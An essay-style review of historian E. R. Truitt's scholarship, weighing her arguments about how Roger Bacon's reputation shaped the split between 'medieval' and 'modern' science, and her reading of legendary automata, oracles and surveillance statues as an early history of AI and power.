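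*Roger Bacon's Optics* (American Institute of Physics, 2024) describes a small trace of this debt in a book printed at Frankfurt in 1614. The book contains Bacon's optics and a treatise on burning mirrors attributed to him. The treatise uses "mukefi", a Latin spelling of the Arabic word for "parabolic". The printer misprinted it as "vmkefi", and an early owner, who must have known the word or worked out what it should be, corrected it by hand.

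### The machines he described

Bacon predicted fast vehicles that needed no animals, machines for human flight, and diving bells to explore the seabed. He also wrote of mirrors and lenses that could burn whole armies or frighten them with illusions, and of alchemical processes that could prolong life. Many of these appear in his *Letter on the Hidden Powers of Art and Nature*, whose full title dismisses magic as invalid. He wanted to show that human skill working with natural powers could do what people credited to magic.

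Bacon described machines but, unlike the painters and metalsmiths at Hesdin, left none. Truitt uses his descriptions as evidence of what he thought knowledge was for. In *Knowledge and Power*, Truitt (2022) places these descriptions in the context of courts, where rulers paid for work in medicine, astral science, optics, engineering and alchemy. Practitioners in these fields valued practical results and knowledge gained through the senses. Bacon used examples from the legends of Alexander, a king tutored by Aristotle, to show a pope how such knowledge could serve power.

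This setting changes the meaning of his predictions. Kedar and Hackett edited the journal issue that contains the article, and their introduction, *Roger Bacon Within the Medieval Setting* (2021), highlights Truitt's point about progress. Bacon thought a better future was possible because people had once possessed the necessary knowledge, which he hoped to recover. Quoting him on the flying machine but leaving out Alexander makes him seem like a prophet of modern technology rather than a man looking back to ancient wisdom.

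Bacon also expected Christians to benefit most from *scientia experimentalis*. In a 2024 lecture for the American Institute of Physics, Truitt described it as promising "a new future of Christian dominion", to be achieved partly through machines and optical devices.

### The argument of *Necessary Inventions*

Penn Press's page for *Necessary Inventions* gives the publication date as 20 October 2026, although an advance listing gave 8 September. No review seems to have appeared by early December, so the objections below do not come from any published critic of the book.

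Truitt starts from the claim that later writers read Roger Bacon selectively, and that some creatively mistranslated or deliberately distorted him. Francis Bacon, the seventeenth-century advocate of a new natural philosophy, praised Roger Bacon as the exception among medieval schoolmen. In the 1850s William Whewell, the clergyman and philosopher who coined the word "scientist", presented him as an advocate of experiment ahead of his time. By the end of the century many readers thought that Roger Bacon had anticipated the scientific method by centuries.

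There is good evidence that people read Bacon selectively, but some of the selection was accidental. Samuel Jebb's 1733 edition was the first to print the *Opus maius* as a single work, but it omitted the seventh part, on moral philosophy, which connects the sciences with religion. Scholars did not notice the gap until the mid-nineteenth century, and no complete edition appeared until 1897. Bacon's commentaries on Aristotle went unnoticed in a manuscript at Amiens until 1848. To anyone who relied on printed books before then, Bacon therefore seemed less religious and less ordinary than he had been as a teacher at Paris.

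Truitt's earlier plan for the book also complicates this claim. The planned title was *The Stunning Inventions of Roger Bacon*, and she meant to show that Bacon's insistence on machines and instruments was what appealed to natural philosophers of the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries. If so, their image of him as a forerunner was not a complete invention, because it drew on something he really said. They could still exaggerate what he said, and the alchemical text that often circulated with the *Letter* under his name helped them do so.

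Historians had rejected the idea of Bacon as a modern scientist long before Truitt. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Lynn Thorndike and Pierre Duhem argued in the early twentieth century that observation played little part in his science. In 1953 A. C. Crombie revived the case for Bacon's modernity by tracing aspects of modern science to him and other scholars at thirteenth-century Oxford, and Alexandre Koyré accused Crombie of reading later methods into medieval texts. David Lindberg, who edited Bacon's optics, insisted on treating him as a medieval scientist. Hackett (2002), in *Adelard of Bath and Roger Bacon*, considered Bacon's greatest achievement to be combining Greek and Islamic optics. In 2006 Amanda Power published a history of Bacon's changing reputation in England.

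Correcting the false portrait of Bacon is therefore the least original part of Truitt's project. She adds an explanation of the purpose it served. Earlier scholars mostly debated which period Bacon belonged to, but Truitt questions the periods themselves and treats his reputation as evidence of how historians came to divide science into "medieval" and "modern".

### Why the story needed the Middle Ages

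Truitt argues that portraying Bacon as a hero ahead of his time required portraying the Middle Ages as credulous, dogmatic and hostile to reason, and that each picture then seemed to confirm the other. According to Wikipedia's *Roger Bacon*, the American writer Andrew Dickson White took the story further by claiming that the Church repeatedly persecuted and imprisoned Bacon. Both the period and the lone genius were inventions essential to the story, which explains the book's title.

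This argument works well for Whewell and White, but a history of European science does not have to portray the Middle Ages as backward. Grant, in *The foundations of modern science in the Middle Ages*, argues that medieval Europe prepared the way for modern science through Latin translations of Greek and Arabic works, the universities, and other favorable conditions. He gives the Middle Ages a great deal of credit, but his account still centers on Europe. Truitt's criticism of the word "medieval" therefore mostly doesn't apply to his kind of history, and she needs a separate argument against it.

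### The pattern from theology

Truitt's most original claim is that the story of science, in which the modern replaces and surpasses the medieval, follows the pattern of replacement theology, or supersessionism. This is the early Christian teaching that the church had taken Israel's place as God's people. Early Christian writers kept the Hebrew scriptures but read them as a promise that only Christ fulfilled, and so believed that Christians understood them better than Jews did. In Truitt's comparison, Bacon resembles a Hebrew prophet, because he belongs to the old order and his words gain their full meaning only when the new one arrives.

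The resemblance is striking and explains why admirers cared so much about Bacon's predictions, but it does not prove that one came from the other. Islam also presents itself as completing earlier revelations, and Renaissance scholars who despised medieval Latin had their own reasons for placing a dark age between themselves and Rome. The best evidence would be authors who described Bacon in the language of prophecy and fulfillment. Whewell is a promising case because he knew Christian theology professionally.

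RedeemTV's *Faithful friar or scientific sorcerer?* points to a more recent cause, Victorian Protestants who admired science and disliked Catholicism, and so could not believe that Bacon was both a devout friar and an important scientist. They would have thought the Middle Ages backward because the period was Catholic. Truitt's explanation could still be true, since Protestants also believed they had replaced a corrupt older church. But ordinary religious rivalry could account for much of what she attributes to a pattern from late antiquity.

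### Europe as the only birthplace

Truitt argues that the story of Bacon also presented Europe as the only place where science could begin. In the abstract of a lecture at Columbia University (2022), she explains that later writers had to ignore much of what Bacon wrote and erase his deep engagement with scholars in the Arabic tradition. Portraying Bacon as a genius who owed nothing to his own age makes him seem to owe nothing to other times or cultures either, and leaving out Ibn al-Haytham makes science appear to pass from one Englishman to the next.

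This is the most persuasive part of the argument, because anyone can compare Bacon's optics with his sources. But Bacon's own aims complicate it. The publisher's summary says that he "borrowed, synthesized, and Christianized" what he found in Arabic texts, and he wanted the results to strengthen Christendom. The Victorians erased his sources, but Bacon already believed that knowledge from elsewhere had its proper use in Christian hands.

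Restoring the Arabic sources proves that science in Latin Christendom depended on Islamdom, which Grant accepts, but it does not explain why the changes of the seventeenth century happened where they did. Explaining that would require comparing institutions, patrons and working practices in several societies, which a study of one man's reputation does not do.

### Does the origin of a story discredit it?

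Histories that follow the replacement pattern Truitt objects to can still be true, even if the pattern came from theology. For example, in the seventeenth century Johannes Kepler's account of vision, in which the eye forms an image on the retina, replaced the one that Bacon had learned from Ibn al-Haytham.

The origin of a pattern matters more when the pattern has led historians to leave things out. Historians who expect the new to surpass the old have little reason to check what Bacon, a thirteenth-century friar, owed to Ibn al-Haytham, an eleventh-century scholar in Cairo. Knowing where this pattern came from lets Truitt explain why so many people made the same mistake. The proof that it was a mistake comes from Bacon's texts and does not depend on the pattern's origin.

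Her argument more seriously weakens the belief that "medieval" and "modern" are neutral labels. If the boundary between them began as a judgment about who had surpassed whom, historians who use it should ask whether they are still making that judgment. They can keep using the words, since Truitt herself uses "medieval" as a convenient name for a stretch of centuries.

The advance description of Truitt's *Necessary Inventions* (2026) makes the much larger claim that modern science is "Christian, medieval, and bound up with concepts of replacement and superiority". Evidence about how people told the history of science cannot establish this. Even if Whewell's view of Bacon were entirely wrong, that would not affect whether a measurement of the rainbow was right.

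## Artificial intelligence before computers

In her later essays and talks, Truitt treats figures like the golden watcher at Troy as part of the history of artificial intelligence. She discusses objects in old texts that perceive, judge, speak or predict, most of which nobody ever built.

### From robots to AI

In 2015, the year *Medieval Robots* came out, Truitt published an essay called "Preternatural Machines" in the online magazine Aeon. "Preternatural" described marvels that were extraordinary but not miraculous. An extract on ArtsJournal, evidently from this essay, calls the automata in medieval texts "apparent anachronisms". A March 2016 article in The Atlantic, also published by Nextgov as *What Exactly is a Robot?*, cited the essay only for the roaring lions of Constantinople. The article was mainly about who controls robots, a question Truitt later took up too.

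Truitt's two talks at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, in 2017 and 2018, brought her into a group that was studying stories about AI. The centre ran workshops on the subject with the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, which led to the book *AI Narratives* (Henrickson, 2020). Her chapter, "Demons and Devices: Artificial and Augmented Intelligence before AI", is the second of sixteen in the centre's contents list for the book, between a chapter on Homer and one on the android of Albertus Magnus.

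Two of the book's editors, Cave and Dihal, had already cited her *Medieval Robots* in *The automaton chronicles* (2018), a *Nature* article, on how the Byzantine Empire and the Arab world preserved the mechanical arts. They also called the legendary talking head "a proto-Siri".

Truitt wrote a broader essay for *The Love Makers* (2021), a book by the novelist Aifric Campbell. The essay ranges from Homer to nineteenth-century Europe and sets out Truitt's view of AI and power.

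### Servants, guards and oracles

Truitt's oldest examples are Greek. In Homer, the smith god Hephaestus has golden handmaidens who can move, perceive, judge and speak. The ships of the Phaeacians obey their captains perfectly and avoid obstacles by themselves. Talos, a bronze giant in stories from about 400 BCE, patrols the coast of Crete. Truitt points out that even if such beings are sentient, they have no autonomy. In their chapter on Homer in *AI Narratives*, Liveley and Thomas call them artificial slaves and rank them above an oar but below a human being.

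From about the third century BCE, engineers in Alexandria wrote instructions for building moving figures and mechanical servants. Scholars in Baghdad translated these handbooks into Arabic in the ninth century CE, and makers in the Islamic world improved on the designs. Truitt sees al-Jazari's wheeled wine servers as an echo of the wheeled servants that attend the gods on Olympus. She also connects them with surveillance, because court servants worked where everyone was constantly watched. That link is weak, because pouring wine doesn't imply watching the guests.

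The statues that medieval writers attributed to the Roman poet Virgil are a much better example. He was said to have carved a wooden figure with a bell for each province of the empire. If a province was about to revolt, its statue rang the bell, and a bronze horseman pointed toward the trouble. The machine's entire purpose is to warn a ruler about his subjects, as the golden figures at Troy warned of plots at court.

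Some of the imagined surveillance devices monitored women's chastity. Stories also credited Virgil with the Mouth of Truth, which bit off a woman's fingers if she was not chaste, and another story describes an artificial musician whose music revealed to everyone whether a woman entering was a virgin. In The MIT Press Reader's extract from her essay, Truitt links these devices to noble families' worries about their bloodlines and to men's inability to see women as autonomous people. In other stories, artificial women are themselves the victims, as in a Buddhist tale in which a visiting artist mistakes a mechanical serving girl for a human being and destroys her during violent intercourse.

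The oracles are the brass heads that legend assigned to Albertus Magnus, Robert Grosseteste and Roger Bacon. They could answer any question or predict the future, and most of the stories end with the head broken. In some tales, frightened, ignorant people destroy a learned man's automaton. Truitt compares these with a story in the *Book of Liezi*, an early Chinese Taoist text, in which a king and his court admire the maker's skill. Storytellers could therefore imagine responses to artificial beings other than fear.

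### The argument about power

Truitt's argument in the chapter and the essay rests on three premises:

1. Artificial servants, guards and oracles in old texts mostly work for gods, rulers and other powerful people, often by watching or policing everyone else.
2. Powerful people want AI for the same purposes now.
3. No technology is "revolutionary or transformative" if it strengthens those who already have power.

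Truitt concludes that AI is not new, and that people should doubt promises that it will change society for the better. In her view, the powerful are attracted to a servant that, unlike human guards and servants, never tires, complains, takes a bribe or asks for better conditions.

Henrickson reports the argument without testing it, and the objections that follow are not taken from any review. One is that the texts are good evidence of what courts wanted from intelligent machines, but poor evidence of what anyone else wanted. Rulers paid for much medieval writing and nearly all the expensive machinery. Al-Jazari, for example, designed wine servers because he worked for a court. If a peasant imagined a plow that steered itself, no record of it was left.

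Even the surviving sources are more varied than the argument suggests. In *Its rolling furious eyes*, a 2024 essay in the London Review of Books, James Vincent writes that Riskin considers the Church the greatest sponsor of automata in late medieval Europe. One figure on the organ of Strasbourg Cathedral waved its arm while a hidden man supplied its voice, bellowing bawdy songs at the congregation, so not every automaton policed people. Homer's golden handmaidens help Hephaestus, who is disabled, do his work, so they have as much in common with a wheelchair as with a guard.

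A device can also be new even if people have long wished for it. The airplane was new, though people had told stories about flying for thousands of years. Similarly, a system that actually detected unrest in distant provinces would give a government powers that no Roman emperor had, however familiar the idea was. Truitt's claim that "aspirations, fears, and fantasies" about technology are old is easier to defend than her claim that the objects are old.

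Her claim about transformation depends on what the word means. If transforming society means freeing people, a technology that strengthens rulers cannot do it, but in the ordinary sense of the word it can. A king who could read his courtiers' thoughts would have ended conspiracy and completely changed life at his court while remaining on the throne. Truitt's argument is a good reason to ask who will control a new system before believing that it will benefit everyone, but it is not a reason to expect little change.

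### Demons, stars and programs

Gerbert's talking head is easier to call an AI than a robot, because it answers questions but does not move. Many of the roboticists in the Atlantic's article insisted that a robot must have a body that can act on the world, and Kate Darling of the MIT Media Lab said she regards algorithms as "bots and not robots". Calling these objects artificial intelligence therefore lets Truitt include things that fit awkwardly under the word "robot".

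But some of the stories do not describe artificial intelligence, if that means intelligence that somebody made. In the French Lancelot romances, huge copper knights guard a castle until Lancelot finds the source of their power, a box of evil spirits trapped in copper tubes. The craftsman only gave bodies to spirits that already had minds. The knights resemble the Mechanical Turk, the chess-playing figure of 1770 that Cave and Dihal describe, which won because a person was hiding inside. Gerbert's head does fit the definition, because it works by the stars and has no demon inside it.

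More broadly, Vincent warns against treating ideas of artificial life as one "unbroken lineage" from ancient myth to modern robots. For instance, in the *Argonautica*, a Greek epic of the third century BCE, Talos has a vein of blood under thin skin at his ankle and can die if it is cut. Vincent calls him "more living metal than machine man", though he can seem an obvious robot to people who have not read the epic. Truitt says only that people have kept wanting the same things, not that Talos led to modern robots. Still, her description of the golden figures in a French romance as "killer robots" makes them sound more like modern machines than they do in the poem.

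The objects that people could build were also very different from the ones they imagined. Al-Jazari's wine servers moved but lacked the judgment of Virgil's imaginary statues. *The Musical Boat for a Drinking Party*, an article on another of al-Jazari's machines, suggests asking whether anyone could program such a device to do different things by design. Truitt mentions programmable clocks and fountains in Islamdom, which are technically better candidates for ancestors of the computer than any talking head. She gives them much less space because her essay is mainly about what people wanted from intelligent machines.

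### Other histories of AI

Most histories of AI start much later. Dick (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, opens with a plaque at Dartmouth College, where a 1956 summer workshop gave the field its name. Bory, Natale and Trudel (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence*, give two reasons for the organizers' choice. John McCarthy wanted to avoid any association with cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, and the new term also distinguished the field from the narrower study of automata. Truitt reconnects automata and AI.

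Bory and colleagues cite Truitt's 2020 chapter for the point that imagined intelligences from outside the West fed the Western imagination for centuries. They also criticize histories that present famous precursors, from Leonardo's robot knight to Vaucanson's duck, as steps in technical progress. Gulizia had made a related point in Reviews in History, warning that historians can read industrial worries about artificial life into old automata. Truitt mostly avoids telling a story of progress because she thinks the purposes of these machines have hardly changed, but her approach risks making three thousand years look too much alike.

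John Cohen put myths and modern machines into one history before Truitt did, in a 1963 essay called "Automata in Myth and Science", which he soon expanded into a book on human robots. Truitt went back to the essay in *Mysticism and Machines*, a piece for the magazine *History Today*. She adds the medieval evidence and the argument about power.

Other historians have reached a similar view of power. In *An introduction to the history of AI* (2023), the opening essay of a journal issue, Ali, Dick and colleagues treat AI as part of a "Management Age" that runs from the 1500s to the present, and they reject the idea that it began with Turing in 1950 or at Dartmouth in 1956. They note that the English verb "manage" dates from the mid-sixteenth century. Most of the cases in the issue are from the twentieth century or later, including government programs in India and Argentina that use AI for citizen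 identification and health policy.

This work supplies evidence that Truitt needs for her argument. She says little about particular modern systems, whereas Ali and colleagues cite studies of how the British civil service, the American military and companies such as Palantir and Google have used information technology for hidden political and economic aims. They also stress the human labor behind AI, such as labeling data and moderating content. The old stories described tireless artificial servants, but AI depends on many workers, much as the mechanical monkeys at Hesdin depended on workmen to replace their skins.

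A history of management is more useful than a history of legends for explaining how AI came to serve governments and companies, because historians can trace institutions, budgets and techniques from decade to decade. Nobody has shown that a designer of a surveillance system got the idea from Virgil's statues. Truitt's material is more useful for explaining why the promise of a perfect servant appeals to people so readily.

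### The essays of 2026

Truitt's *Intelligent Artifice: Machine Learning From the Middle Ages to the Enlightenment* (April 2026) introduces four essays in *Social Science Computer Review* on the long history of AI. According to its abstract, the essays deal with the old link between AI and deception, AI's "liberatory potential", and the use of automata to test the limits of humanity. Truitt finds "provocative and unexpected elements of continuity" with current discussions.

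Three articles that the journal published over the next twelve days seem to belong to the group. *Leibniz, Computing, and AI* (2026) is about the philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz, who sketched a view of the world in which information is an organizing principle. *The Human Soul and its Deceptions* (2026) discusses Descartes's claim that no automaton, however lifelike it looked, could pass for an intelligent human. *Writing as an 18th-Century Automaton* (2026) is about the mechanical writer built by the Swiss clockmaking workshop of Jaquet-Droz, and treats AI as part of the history of writing. All three deal with the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, so the fourth essay is probably the medieval one mentioned in the subtitle.

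Deception is a promising link between old automata and AI because it does not require them to work in the same way. Truitt's definition of an automaton already includes objects that only appear to move themselves. Similarly, a machine passes Alan Turing's test if a person who exchanges written messages with it takes it for a human. Bory and colleagues point out that the test therefore measures what the person believes, not what the machine understands. Showmen have long exploited this difference. Eric, a robot that told jokes to a New York theater audience in 1929, probably relied on a hidden speaker or a radio. In the 2010s, the makers of Sophia, a robot with a lifelike face, often exaggerated what it could do, and one of them told Vincent that a smiling robot made people feel that human-level AI might be near.

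### Using the past to design robots

Truitt ends her 2021 essay with the hope that knowing older histories could help people imagine different robots and AI, including ones that "liberate the disempowered". She does not describe such a machine, and her examples are mostly warnings, but some of the Alexandrian devices she discusses are possible models. They were built to show people the physical principles that moved them, and an AI system that made its own workings plain would be a good successor to them.

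In the podcast interview *Medieval Automata and Cathartic Objects* (Klein 2019), Michal Luria, a designer and doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University, discussed a project to test how historical automata could inform modern robotics. A year later, Luria and five co-authors published a short paper, called *Medieval Robots* like Truitt's book, about their plan to reconstruct the Alabaster Chamber from the *Roman de Troie* as a room-sized prototype. They wanted to show it to researchers in robotics, computing and the humanities and start a discussion of experiences with technology that people "may or may not want to consider".

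The abstract does not mention Truitt, but this is very likely the Carnegie Mellon project she advised. The chamber is a good choice because it helps its guests and also spies on them. Someone standing in it might feel that conflict more strongly than a reader of the poem would.

### Obedient machines and present-day AI

Henrickson admired *AI Narratives* but thought it mostly restated a familiar view of intelligent machines as superhuman, slaves, or both. She complained that no chapter dealt adequately with machines' intellectual autonomy. The criticism applies to Truitt's argument, which is mainly about obedience, although some of the oracles she discusses are not fully obedient. In several legends, a brass head speaks only after its master has left the room or fallen asleep, so he never hears the answer he worked for.

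Cave and Dihal trace the story of robots that destroy their makers to Čapek's 1920 play, and they find that ancient humanoid machines mostly reflected simple hopes for an ideal servant or soldier. Truitt is most concerned that a machine will do exactly what a powerful person tells it to.

This sets her apart from people who worry mainly about losing control of AI. She does not seem to have published any statement on catastrophic risk, regulation or alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. Her longest conversation about AI was probably an episode of Many Minds with Adrienne Mayor, a historian of ancient science, released on 30 November 2022, the day OpenAI released ChatGPT. The program notes list power, exoticism, slavery, prediction and justice as themes, along with a comparison of today's main ideas about AI with earlier ones, but do not mention alignment,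 catastrophic risk or regulation.

Truitt's other broadcasts have been more historical. She talked about the Throne of Solomon on BBC Radio 4's *The Rise of the Robots*, according to Bryn Mawr College's *History's Elly Truitt on 'The Rise of the Robots'* (2017). The following year she discussed automata with the historian Simon Schaffer on the BBC's *In Our Time*, according to Braggoscope (2018), an index to that series. She was later a guest on Sinai and Synapses' podcast *Does AI Need History?*, to discuss whether the old quest for artificial life can show what people owe to the machines they make now. In her 2021 essay, Truitt had written that stories about intelligent machines raise that question, but she did not answer it.
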